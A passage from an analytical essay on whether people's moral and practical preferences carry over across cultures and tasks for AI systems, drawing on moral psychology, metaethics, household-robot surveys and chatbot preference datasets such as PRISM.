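For a Philadelphia student in the 1993 study, this is 67/(67 + 7), or 91 per cent. For one of the poorer adults in Recife, it is 83/(83 + 40), or 67 per cent, because many people in that group also thought the uniform rule applied in other countries. These figures are only illustrative, because they rest on one story of each kind and 30 people per group. But they show that a system that learned from students how to interpret the answer would be overconfident in Recife.

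People's answers can also mislead if they understand the question differently than intended. A third of the Philadelphia students accepted the custom in a country where people often push children off swings, probably more from reluctance to criticise foreigners than from indifference to children. The participants in the seven societies may sometimes have reported what people in the distant place would think instead of their own views. Fessler and colleagues could not rule this out, but they doubt it explains their results, partly because the effect of distance varied so much between stories.

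Other people may struggle with the hypothetical itself. Royzman and colleagues found that Americans who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. They suggest this could explain the class differences found in Brazil and Philadelphia, which is speculative because they didn't compare rich and poor participants. The possibility is still a reason for a system to ask the question more concretely before relying on the answer.

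Asking for reasons can also show that a rule someone considers universal depends on a local belief. Someone in Bhubaneswar might say that widows everywhere should avoid fish because it arouses desire. The concern behind this answer may be widely shared, but the rule depends on a belief about food that a widow in Chicago is unlikely to hold. A system that recorded only "wrong everywhere" would apply the rule in Chicago too, because it would have no record of that belief.

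Even a clear, well-explained answer shows only what the speaker thinks. Most of the poorer adults in Philadelphia said it would be wrong in any country to eat the family dog, and nearly all the students at the university nearby disagreed. A preference can therefore be local even when the people who hold it are sure that it applies to everyone. Asking people whether a rule holds elsewhere is best suited to predicting what they themselves will want after moving or after a rule changes, and the system has to ask their new neighbours separately.

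Direct tests of language models on Turiel's task are hard to find. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports an experiment related to his question about authority. Nine models answered factual and moral questions after being told which answer an authority or a majority favoured. On factual questions, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, followed the cue 20.9 per cent of the time when it pointed to the right answer and 6.4 per cent when it pointed to a wrong one. On moral questions, the figures were 15.3 and 13.1 per cent, so the model barely distinguished right cues from wrong ones. However, without any cue, the nine models averaged only 50.3 per cent on the moral questions, close to chance, so they had little knowledge with which to resist a wrong cue. The experiment also didn't test whether the models think a teacher's permission can make hitting acceptable, which is a different question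 from whether they defer to an expert's opinion that an act is right.

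## Why wide agreement does not by itself justify transfer

If everyone in a new town gives a system the same answer about a rule, the system can predict what they want, but their agreement doesn't establish whether acting on that answer would be right. A preference is shared if people in the new context hold it too, and justified if there are good reasons to act on it there.

A preference can be shared without being justified. Free citizens in Plato's day generally thought it acceptable to keep slaves. A system that learned this in Athens could have predicted quite well what slave owners in other Greek cities wanted, but serving them would have meant helping them do a serious wrong.

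A preference can also be justified without being widely shared. In a country where nearly everyone eats meat, a few people refuse it because pigs and chickens can suffer. That is a good reason, even if others think it is outweighed, and it is no weaker when few people act on it. A system that kept only popular preferences would discard the preference for not eating meat.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, connects this to the distinction between facts and values. What people choose or believe is a fact about them, and they could be mistaken. He concludes that learning from people's existing choices is not enough to make an AI system ethical.

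### When agreement is evidence

Agreement can still be evidence that a moral view is right. Suppose a moral question has a right answer, yes or no, and both are equally likely at the outset. Five societies consider it independently, and each has a 60 per cent chance of getting it right. If all five say yes, the odds that yes is right are (0.6/0.4)⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88 per cent.

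If four of the societies copied the fifth, their agreement counts as one opinion, and the probability that they are right is only 60 per cent. Societies trade with, convert and conquer one another, so a survey of 90 societies doesn't provide 90 independent opinions. If each society has only a 40 per cent chance of being right because they all share a bias, a unanimous yes lowers the probability to 12 per cent. The citizens who approved of slavery had such a bias, since many of them profited from it.

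### Mackie's argument from relativity

This calculation assumes that moral questions have right answers. The philosopher J. L. Mackie (1977) argued in *Ethics* that people make morality rather than discover it. His argument from relativity goes roughly like this:

1. Moral codes differ between societies, between periods, and between groups within a society.
2. These codes may reflect different ways of life, or they may be attempts to perceive objective values, most of them badly distorted.
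3. Different ways of life explain the variation better.
4. So there are probably no objective values.

Mackie accepted that the first premise is only a fact of anthropology. The philosopher James Rachels similarly argued that people's different beliefs about right and wrong don't show that there is no truth about the matter, as an Oxford University Press study guide summarises. The argument therefore depends on the third premise.

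Mackie thought, for example, that people approve of monogamy mainly because they live in monogamous societies, rather than living that way because they approve of it. Enke's tentative evidence that trade affected the morals in folk tales fits the view that the way people live shapes their morals.

Defenders of objective values compare moral disagreement to disagreement in science, where people once wrongly thought the Sun went round the Earth. Philosophy Level's *Mackie's Argument from Relativity* answers that new evidence usually settles scientific disputes, whereas moral disputes can last for centuries between people who have the same facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* also treats this persistence as part of what the argument must explain. But people in moral disputes often disagree about the facts too, and some, like slave owners,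 have a lot to lose by changing their minds. This could explain many moral errors even if objective values exist, so the third premise is less secure than it looks.

Mackie's explanation can also account for agreement. People everywhere raise children, share food and depend on neighbours, so they might develop similar rules even if there were no objective values. The theory of morality-as-cooperation offers such an explanation.

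### Duncker on what an act means

Another reply is that the differences in the first premise are often superficial. Different moral codes may turn out to be the same general principles applied in different circumstances, according to Lancaster University's *Ethical Relativism*. The psychologist Karl Duncker gave a careful early version of this argument in 1939, which Ragsdale quotes and develops in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*.

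Duncker asked whether people who approve of a practice and people who condemn it are judging the same thing. He argued that ethical relativists, who saw nothing constant behind differing moral codes, had overlooked an act's situational meaning. By this he meant the features of the situation, as the person acting sees it, that are relevant to what they do. His example was lending money at interest. In biblical times, people usually borrowed out of desperate need, so charging them interest exploited them. Under capitalism, many people borrow to make a profit, and it seems fair for the lender to get a share. In Duncker's view, people still condemn exploitation, but lending at interest no longer typically involves it.

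In the scoring formula, the feature values $\phi_i$ have changed but the weights $w_i$ have not. A system that recorded both cases as "charging interest" would wrongly infer that people's values had reversed. If it had instead learned the objection to exploiting people in need, it could accept a business loan and still object to a lender who charges hungry families high rates.

Duncker went further and proposed that whenever valuations differ, meanings differ too, which is much harder to establish. Ragsdale applies this claim to abortion, where the two sides often disagree about whether the foetus is fully human. But that question is partly a moral one about who deserves protection, so the disagreement about meaning may itself be a disagreement about values.

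Ragsdale also asked people to explain values they had ranked, and found that those who ranked equality first meant something very different by it from those who ranked it last. But people may describe a value unattractively because they already care little about it. And if we can redescribe every disagreement about values as a disagreement about meaning, no evidence could reveal a basic difference in values.

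Mackie granted that shared principles can produce different rules in different circumstances, but he thought this only partly answered his argument. People base some moral judgments on an immediate "moral sense" rather than on general principles, and its responses vary. The interviews about the flag and the family dog support him, because many adults who said that an act hurt nobody still thought it wrong in every country. Some people might give up such reactions on reflection, but a system can't assume they will. Duncker's explanation works well for moneylending, and a learner should look for similar explanations elsewhere but not expect always to find one.

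### How three philosophers would read the surveys

Surveys suggest that societies share many concerns but give them different weights. In Mexico, for example, respondents scored authority slightly above care, while in many other countries care came first. Suppose a Mexican teenager's grandfather has forbidden a visit to a sick friend, and the teenager asks a chatbot that has learned to put care first about it. Philosophers could agree on the survey results and still disagree about which weights the chatbot should use.

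Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, and they may take the shared concerns as a sign that people in many places have noticed the same real reasons. They can explain differences in how societies weigh those concerns as mistakes, or as sensible responses to different circumstances, such as a dangerous neighbourhood where obeying an elder keeps teenagers safe. But they still need a way to tell which societies are mistaken, and the survey doesn't provide one.

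Moral relativists hold that what is right depends on a society's code, so on this view the chatbot should start from the Mexican weights. Kagan points out in *Answering Moral Skepticism* that if a society's code settles what its members may do, there are still right and wrong answers about what each of them may do. For example, it is wrong to drive on the right in Britain. Relativists also have to say which group's code applies, because the teenager's country, religion, social class and family may all have different codes.

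Rachels objected that relativism leaves no grounds for criticising any society's code, including one's own, and makes moral progress hard to understand. A relativist can reply that reformers often appeal to principles their society already accepts, for example by asking why women don't have a right that is supposed to belong to everyone. This reply is weaker when a code is consistently cruel.

Constructivists think moral principles are right if people would agree on them through a suitable process of reasoning. On this view, the shared concerns give the teenager and the grandfather reasons that each can recognise, but a survey average can't settle how to weigh those reasons. A constructivist would ask which rule about obedience both could accept if neither could impose it. However, the answer depends on how one sets up the process, including who takes part and what they know.

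None of these positions follows from the fact that values vary. Ragsdale, drawing on the philosophers Richard Brandt and William Frankena, separates three claims that people often confuse. Descriptive relativism is the claim that groups have basic differences in values. Metaethical relativism is the claim that there is no valid way to decide which of two conflicting values is correct. Normative relativism is the claim that people should follow their own group's values, or tolerate those of others. "Always follow local values" is a form of normative relativism and needs its own defence. Mackie's argument can't provide one because he thought all claims about moral rightness were false, as an MIT OpenCourseWare handout explains.

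### Choosing principles fairly

Engineers can't wait for philosophers to settle which moral theory is true. Gabriel argues that they don't have to, because they need only a fair way to choose principles. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of reasonable pluralism, he reasons that even someone who had found the true theory could not convince everyone else through evidence and reason alone. Building that theory into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reasonably disagree.

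One fair method is Rawls's thought experiment of the veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. People who might turn out to be slaves would be unlikely to choose slavery, however popular it was. Gabriel expects that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe, and perhaps subject to human control. He thinks they might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. But these are his guesses about an imaginary choice, and real people haven't agreed to them.

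Another method is to combine people's actual views. Suppose three equally large communities rank three concerns:

| Community | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Care | Loyalty | Authority |
| B | Loyalty | Authority | Care |
| C | Authority | Care | Loyalty |

Suppose that, of three voters, two put care above loyalty, two put loyalty above authority, and two put authority above care. Majority voting then gives no overall ranking, because each value loses to another. The economist Kenneth Arrow and others proved more generally that every rule for combining individual rankings violates at least one of a set of seemingly mild requirements. Gabriel is more hopeful about discussion followed by a vote, which can make a decision legitimate even when no voting rule is perfect. But someone still has to decide who votes, and a majority can vote for an injustice.

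Gabriel's remaining method is to look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people with different moral outlooks each accept for their own reasons. He thinks a system will eventually need principles that are more global than one society's principles of justice, because oppressive practices can have wide local support, groups with different values come into conflict, and AI often operates across borders.

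### Human rights as a common floor

Human rights are his leading candidate. Some people support them because they think human life is sacred, others because they see these rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) develop this idea by proposing human rights as a baseline that communities can add to. They accept that respecting human rights is necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI.

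A floor of this kind would let a household robot adopt most local rules while refusing a few. It could follow any family's rule about shoes but refuse an order to lock an adult daughter in the house, even in a town where most people approved.

Gabriel notes that people widely accept rights against harm, but these only rule actions out. Rights to goods such as health care would give a system more guidance but have less support. He also cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on principles such as fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they mean.

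An overlapping consensus makes a principle less of an imposition, because people have endorsed it themselves, but it doesn't prove that the principle is true. Human rights can therefore be defended by their popularity in this limited sense without circularity, even though popularity alone can't justify a norm. Gabriel himself warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since people today may be making moral errors as serious as those of the past.

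### Whose universal values?

Critics doubt that such lists are universal. Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues in *Culture in the Code* that "human values" in AI often means Western ones. A list can also rest on one culture's idea of what a person is. Many AI researchers treat a person as a separate individual whose values show up as measurable preferences. In Ubuntu, a family of African philosophies, people become persons through their relationships, and rights and responsibilities are communal. Schmer-Galunder adds that anthropologists spent decades mistaking one culture's logic for a universal one, often while working for colonial governments.

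Prabhakaran and colleagues reply that the history of human rights is less Western than critics suggest. The committee that drafted the Universal Declaration of 1948 included representatives from China, Chile, Lebanon and India, and people have since used human rights to resist both authoritarian governments and foreign intervention. This is a good answer to the charge that the West simply imposed these rights, but a weaker one to the point about personhood, because people can claim a right and still object to how a company in California interprets it.

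The critics face a difficulty too, because anyone who thinks it wrong everywhere to impose foreign values treats at least one value as universal. Schmer-Galunder wants affected communities to have more authority over how systems interpret their values. This would help when outsiders have misunderstood a practice, but it would help the locked-in daughter less if her father spoke for the community. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want both individuals and communities to choose the goals that AI systems pursue for them, but in this case the daughter's choice conflicts with the community's.

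### What a claim of portability requires

A survey showing that most people value freedom doesn't by itself justify a company in making its robot refuse to lock people in, wherever it works. The company needs a reason that would still hold if the survey had come out the other way, such as the harm to the person locked in. It also needs to check why a door would be locked in each home, because the lock may protect a toddler or someone with dementia who wanders at night.

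The people a rule burdens should have a say in whether it is justified, which here means asking the daughter as well as her parents. The company should also state what would lead it to change the rule, and give people in each country a way to challenge it.

Rules about shoes need much less defence because they are conventions. If a family follows one, that is usually reason enough for a robot to follow it in their home, but it is no reason to follow it in another family's home.

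## What people want household robots to do

Most of the evidence so far concerns what people want from other people, and they may want something different from a robot. In interviews for *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home* (Ajaykumar, 2023), older adults preferred physical help from robots to social or care-related support, as earlier research had also found. How a robot should do a job is harder to settle, because doing it one way often means neglecting something else the household cares about.

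### Six dilemmas in the United States and China

Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of domestic robots' normative behavior across cultures*, asked 301 people in the United States and 435 in China about conflicts between norms for household robots. Each person read 15 short scenarios in which a robot had to choose between ten norms: safety, consideration for people's feelings, privacy, data security, efficiency, obeying social rules, following the owner's commands, accommodating what people are doing, honesty and loyalty to the owner.

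Each action the robot could take stood for one norm. Respondents rated every action from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so they could approve of two actions that the robot couldn't take together. The researchers also randomly varied details, such as whether an emergency was a fire or a burst pipe, to see how much the situation mattered.

The table gives average ratings for five of the scenarios. The last column is the share of the variation in ratings that lies between the two countries.

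| Situation | Robot's action | US | China | Between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone approaches on the wrong side of a hallway | Keep right, to obey social rules | 2.65 | 3.34 | 4% |
| | Move over, to accommodate the person | 5.61 | 4.64 | 9% |
| Someone wants an opinion on an outfit | Answer honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 | 5% |
| | Answer tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 | 10% |
| An emergency arises while the owner is in the bathroom | Go straight in | 5.35 | 4.56 | 4% |
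| | Knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 | 2% |
| A dinner guest may be allergic to a dish | Interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 | 6% |
| | Do nothing, out of good manners | 1.66 | 4.21 | 39% |
| A grocery order lacks payment details | Ask the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 | 5% |
| | Look them up in past orders | 3.72 | 4.47 | 4% |

In the sixth scenario, the robot has seen an accident and an investigator wants its evidence. Across both countries, respondents most preferred that the robot hand over evidence only if its owner told it to (5.40). Always telling the truth came second (4.71), and giving evidence only when it helped the owner came last (3.95).

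Country explains 10 per cent or less of the variation for nine of the ten actions in the table, all except staying silent about the allergy. That is about as little as it explains of the variation in people's values.

In the allergy case, both groups gave their highest rating to a third action, telling only the owner. If the owner has gone out to the car, the robot has to choose between interrupting and staying silent. The Americans preferred interrupting by nearly three points, while the Chinese respondents slightly preferred silence.

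### Where the differences come from

Each of these gaps could come from weights, beliefs, customs or saliency. The allergy gap probably comes from beliefs. Li and colleagues point out that food allergies are less common in Asian countries and that people there take them less seriously. Someone who expects the guest to get an itchy mouth, rather than stop breathing, can reasonably put manners first. If so, the two groups may care equally about a guest's safety.

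This explanation is plausible but untested, because the survey didn't ask how dangerous people thought the allergy was. If beliefs about the danger explain the gap, it should be smaller among respondents who read that the allergy was severe than among those who read that it was slight, but the researchers don't report this comparison. The Chinese average of 4.21 is close to the neutral point of 4, so it is better evidence of indifference or disagreement among respondents than of a wish for silence.

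Saliency explains several differences between situations. People were more willing to have the robot walk into the bathroom during a fire than after a pipe burst. They were less willing to have it keep right when the person in the hallway was elderly or disabled. Americans rated telling the truth about the accident at 4.70 when the owner was not responsible and 3.99 when the owner was. A robot could handle such cases with the calibrated features described earlier.

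The outfit case looks at first like a difference in weights, with Americans caring more about honesty and Chinese respondents more about feelings. But the Chinese ratings depended heavily on whose outfit it was:

| Whose outfit | Honest answer, China | Tactful answer, China |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's | 4.16 | 5.40 |
| A friend's | 4.20 | 5.63 |
| A stranger's | 5.61 | 4.47 |

When the robot was dealing with a stranger, Chinese respondents favoured honesty slightly more than the average American did. Most of the national difference therefore comes from views on how the robot should treat its owner and the owner's friends. Americans' answers did not vary significantly with the relationship, so the rule that feelings matter more among friends also seems to be local.

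In the accident case, Americans seem to have rated always telling the truth lower than Chinese participants did, which counts against the idea that Americans simply value honesty more. If about half the Americans read each version, their average rating was about 4.35, and the Chinese average must have been about 5.0 to give the overall average of 4.71. A system that learned from the outfit case that Americans put honesty first would have been wrong about the accident case.

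The hallway case is more likely to reflect a difference in weights. Both groups were judging the same simple rule and probably agreed on the relevant facts. Chinese respondents gave more importance to the rule, while Americans gave more to accommodating the person breaking it. Li and colleagues connect this to earlier research that found stricter norms in East Asia than in the West.

The groceries may be another such case, in which Americans give more weight to data security and less to efficiency. Or Americans may think a leak is more likely, or have a different idea of what a robot is for. Li and colleagues suggest that Chinese respondents saw the robot as more autonomous, while Americans saw it as a machine that should follow rules and its owner's commands.

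Custom may explain the bathroom case, since knocking is a conventional way to show respect for privacy. Li and colleagues suggest that people in the two countries may differ in how invasive they find the same intrusion, or in whether they think a robot has to follow rules like knocking. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. The ratings also average over both emergencies, so they don't show that Chinese respondents would want the robot to knock during a fire.

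### Problems with the survey

The samples came from online platforms and differed in age and gender as well as nationality. The American respondents were 41 years old on average and 51 per cent were women, while the Chinese respondents were 31 on average and 64 per cent were women. Some of the differences in the table may therefore be due to age rather than nationality.

Chinese averages were also closer to the neutral point for seven of the ten actions. A habit of avoiding strong answers could produce this pattern and might explain part of the gap on asking for payment details, but it couldn't explain why the two groups preferred opposite answers about the outfit.

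Li and colleagues published results for only the six of 15 scenarios they found most informative. The other nine may well show smaller differences, so the published results probably exaggerate how much people in the two countries disagree.

The actions respondents rated also included reasons. In the hallway, they rated moving over "to accommodate" the person separately from moving over for safety, though the robot would do the same thing in both cases. Someone who wanted the robot to move could still have given one of these a low rating because they disliked the reason. Finally, everyone was rating an imaginary robot, and it is easy for someone who has never lived with a robot to say that it should burst into the bathroom.

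### How a robot arm should move

Some preferences, such as how a robot should move its arm, are hard to put into words. *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration* (Hertel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of these preferences at the University of Massachusetts Lowell. People first demonstrated a household task, such as putting a dish in a dishwasher, then tried different versions of the robot's motion while the system estimated what they liked. When people moved on to another task, such as closing the dishwasher, the robot tried to reuse what it had learned from the first.

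The system offered only versions that could not do better on one goal without doing worse on another, and a study with 10 people supported this design. In the main study, with 20 people, preferences differed between tasks and between individuals. Preferred smoothness in particular varied significantly from task to task, so a setting learned from loading the dishwasher was a poor guide to the setting people would prefer for closing it.

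Even so, Hertel and colleagues found that people generally wanted the robot to move smoothly, and much more smoothly than they had moved themselves. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from what people do. People may move jerkily because they can't do any better, and a robot that copied them would learn their limitations along with their preferences.

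The study used only short tasks and a single robot arm. With so few people, some of the variation between tasks could also come from individual inconsistency, since a person might choose different settings for the same motion on different days.

*Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (Canal, Torras and Alenyà, 2021) assumes that preferences about a robot's speed and talkativeness carry over between tasks, but treats how close it should bring a spoon as specific to feeding. In the experiment, robot arms offered people an empty spoon, fitted a shoe and helped them into a jacket. Most participants could tell when the robot was following the preferences they had chosen, and they were more satisfied when it did. People can therefore usefully state such preferences in advance, but the Lowell results are a reason to check whether someone who wants the robot to move slowly while feeding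 them also wants that when it helps them into a jacket.

### Carrying a preference from a short task to a longer one

Preferences about the order of work may carry over better than preferences about motion. In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021) had 19 graduate students do a six-step assembly task and build a model aeroplane in 17 steps, both without a robot's help. From the short task, the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to six features: staying with the same part, staying with the same tool, and doing physically or mentally demanding steps early or late. They then used those weights to predict what that person would do next while building the aeroplane.

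The predictions were right 87 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for picking at random among the available steps. But a model with the same features and random weights was right 83 per cent of the time. Most of the improvement over chance therefore came from knowing which features matter to people in general, and each person's own weights added only about four percentage points. Those weights helped more at the first step, when three actions were possible and the model chose correctly for 11 of the 19 people.

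One failure involved a person who liked to leave physically demanding steps until the end. In the short task, this person's last three steps also happened to take more mental effort than the first three, so the model wrongly inferred that they wanted to put off mental effort too. The robot that only ever moved shoes out of the hallway had the same problem.

Another person liked to do mentally demanding steps early but left one of them, screwing on a propeller hub, until the end. The researchers suspect this person was afraid of breaking the propellers. The short task had not revealed this concern, so the weights learned from that task could not have predicted the choice.

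*Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues, 2023) added a real robot that helped people during the assembly. This time, the system started with the weights from the short task and corrected them whenever it predicted wrongly. People waited less and had a better experience than with a robot that only reacted to them.

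In simulations from the same project, transferred preferences helped a little when users' preferences stayed the same: starting from the transferred weights gave 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 69 per cent from random weights. For simulated users whose preferences were very different in the second task, uncorrected weights gave 62 per cent accuracy and corrected ones 69 per cent, so corrections recovered much of the loss.

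In USC Viterbi's *Robots Predict Human Intention for Faster Builds* (2023), the researcher Stefanos Nikolaidis says he expects results for cooking and rearranging furniture to be similar to those for assembling a model aeroplane, but his team had not yet tested this in homes.

### Getting used to a robot

A person's preferences about a robot can change even when the robot and the house stay the same. *Living with Robots* (Koay, Syrdal and colleagues, 2007) describes a study in which 33 people visited a house at the University of Hertfordshire. A robot approached them in the living room, and they pressed a button when it was as close as they wanted. Twelve of them kept coming for five weeks, completing eight sessions of about an hour each.

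In the first week, people let a mechanical-looking robot come closer than a humanlike one. They also let a robot come closer when it approached from the front and to one side (552 millimetres on average) than when it came straight at them (583 millimetres). Both differences faded among the 12 people who continued, and their average distance from the robot fell from 565 millimetres in the first week to 514 in the fifth.

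People continued to care why the robot was approaching. Over the three weeks of distance measurements, the 12 participants let it come to 499 millimetres away when it brought a tray of cups for them to examine. They stopped it at 567 millimetres when they were giving it voice commands and at 583 when it was only passing by. A robot that had learned its distances on the first day would still have been right to come closer with a tray, but it might have kept avoiding direct approaches after everyone had stopped minding them.

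The tray result may reflect need more than preference, because people can't examine cups that are out of reach. Most participants did not name the tray task as the most comfortable kind of approach. They also seemed to care about being able to stop the robot. In the fifth week, five of the 12 found the tray task the most comfortable when pressing the button stopped the robot, but only one did when the button just recorded their preference and the robot continued to a preset distance.

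These changes are suggestive at best. The fall in average distance narrowly missed statistical significance, and 12 people are too few to establish that a difference has disappeared. A larger study supports the point that first impressions are a poor guide. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk placed 70 robots in people's homes for up to six months (*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, 2016). Users' opinions of the robot fell at first and rose again later, so the results of a single customer survey would depend on when it was done.

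### What robot models choose by default

A robot may also have leanings that it learned from neither its old household nor its new one. Many household robots in development plan their actions using vision-language models, which process images and text together. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten of these models on 8,707 household scenes. In one scene, there is water on the hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot could mop up the water for safety or try to comfort her.

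When asked for the most appropriate action, the models all tended to favour safety and accommodating people over privacy and data security. This tendency shows in their Bradley-Terry scores, which were calculated by counting each chosen action as a win for its value over the values of the rejected ones.

The models were then told which value to put first. When that value matched a model's default choice, the model picked a suitable action 65 to 80 per cent of the time. When it conflicted with the default, the model did so only 13 to 25 per cent of the time, about as often as if it had picked at random. A model that always stuck to its default would have scored zero on these cases, so the instructions did change some choices, but often to another wrong action.

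Misunderstanding the actions explains only part of this. Even when a model correctly identified which value an action served, it followed a conflicting instruction just 16 to 29 per cent of the time. Such a robot might therefore still enter the bathroom after a family told it to put privacy first.

These results describe models and are no evidence of what residents want. Language models generated the scenes, the possible actions and the reactions of the people in them, and an image generator made the pictures. The fictional people have backgrounds taken from real survey respondents in 64 countries, but none of those respondents said what a robot should do. So the study can't show that the models give privacy less weight than real households do. Li and colleagues' respondents provide slight evidence for this, since both groups preferred a robot that asked for payment details to one that looked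 them up.

The ten models were also small, most with two to eight billion parameters, and larger ones may follow instructions better. After Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models on part of the dataset, its success with conflicting instructions rose from 18 to 78 per cent on scenes it had not seen. On a separate set of questions unrelated to robots, its accuracy in following a stated value rose only from 48 to 53.5 per cent, so most of its gain was specific to scenes like those it had trained on.

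## What preference datasets for language models show

Chatbots have produced far more evidence about people's preferences than household robots have, because developers collect hundreds of thousands of human choices between chatbot responses. These datasets can show which preferences stay the same when the user, country, language or task changes, as long as the responses people chose between gave them a chance to express those preferences.

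### From choices to a reward model

To build a preference dataset, researchers take a set of prompts, have language models write several candidate responses to each, and ask people which response they prefer. They then use these choices to train a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single score, $r(x,y)$, for response $y$ to prompt $x$. As Wu, Balashankar and colleagues explain in *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024), training often relies on the Bradley-Terry model. It adjusts the reward model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

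$$L=-\ln\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the person chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected, so the fraction is the probability that the reward model gives to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, further training makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

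The reward model's score depends on the prompt and the response, but not on who is asking. Gârbacea gives the example of a dataset in which 60 per cent of people prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer answers with careful caveats. The loss is lowest when the direct answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, points higher. Best-of-n selection would then give everyone the direct answer. As with the Moral Machine averages, a lead this small could mean either that people are divided or that they are almost indifferent.

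### Fifteen hundred people and 21 models

Researchers can find out who prefers what only if they record who made each choice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) does this for 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries. Participants described themselves and what they wanted from a language model, and were then asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt in no more than about 50 words, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

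In the opening survey, people mostly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, where ratings averaged 54 and varied widely. These general ratings correlated only weakly with what people said about the responses they chose, though Kirk and colleagues suggest that the design of the task may have weakened the correlation.

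The models' ranking depended on the topic. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did very well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. The ranking also depended on where people lived. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. Some of these regional shifts may be due to chance, because random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings.

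Participants disagreed even when they asked the same thing, so topic choice alone doesn't explain the disagreement. In one cluster of near-identical prompts, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

No model suited a majority. In the American sample, the most popular model came first 45 per cent of the time against three others, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The researchers also simulated letting a small group pick one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose instead of a representative 100, average satisfaction across the whole population seemed slightly higher, but people who weren't white were worse off.

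### What people chose and what models write

PRISM's participants could choose only among responses that models happened to generate. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, and picked one of four responses to each, in a language of their country. The researchers had prepared three of the responses by hand, two expressing opposite values and one balanced. The fourth was the usual response of Meta's Llama 3.3.

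Most of the prompts were about two dimensions on which values are known to vary worldwide. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. A traditional or survival response scored 0, a balanced one 0.5, and a secular or self-expression one 1. A person's position on each dimension was the average score of the responses they chose.

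In all five countries, scores clustered around the balanced point, but a substantial share of people leaned clearly towards each of the four combinations of values. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, almost all of each model's answers fell into the secular and self-expression combination.

The researchers took the lowest score that any model reached on each of the two value dimensions. Only 41 per cent of people scored at least that high on both. This figure compares people's values with the models' and doesn't measure how many of the models' answers people would have disliked.

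The human scores are also rough. About 14 of the 20 prompts each person saw concerned these two dimensions, or seven per dimension if they were split evenly, so some of the variation within countries must come from inconsistent choices. The main analysis also left out all cases where someone chose Llama's usual response, so it may understate how well models' ordinary answers suit people. But neither problem could explain why all 21 models lean the same way.

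The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. A model's default values therefore depend partly on the language of the prompt, even when the request is the same.

*Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) found a similar narrowness in storytelling. Wu and Piper collected 588 morals that people in 14 language communities drew from summaries of novels, then had models do the same. Human raters preferred the morals written by GPT-4o and Gemini, but these varied less between languages and covered fewer values than people's did. Rating answers one at a time could therefore favour a model that gives everyone much the same lesson. The differences between language communities were small, however. Two people's morals for the same story were only slightly more alike when they wrote in the same language (by 0.011,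 on top of a similarity of 0.42), and this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Why similar responses hide differences

If every candidate response expresses the same values, people's choices can't reveal which values they prefer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular reply.

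In the scoring formula, suppose a religious user gives religious comfort a weight of 2, a secular user gives it −2, and both give good writing a weight of 1. If two secular replies differ by one unit in writing quality, both users will choose the better-written one 73 per cent of the time. Neither reply contains religious comfort, so its weight cancels out, and no number of such choices would distinguish the two users. If the better-written reply is instead paired with an equally well-written religious one, the religious user picks the religious reply 88 per cent of the time and the secular user picks it 12 per cent of the time.

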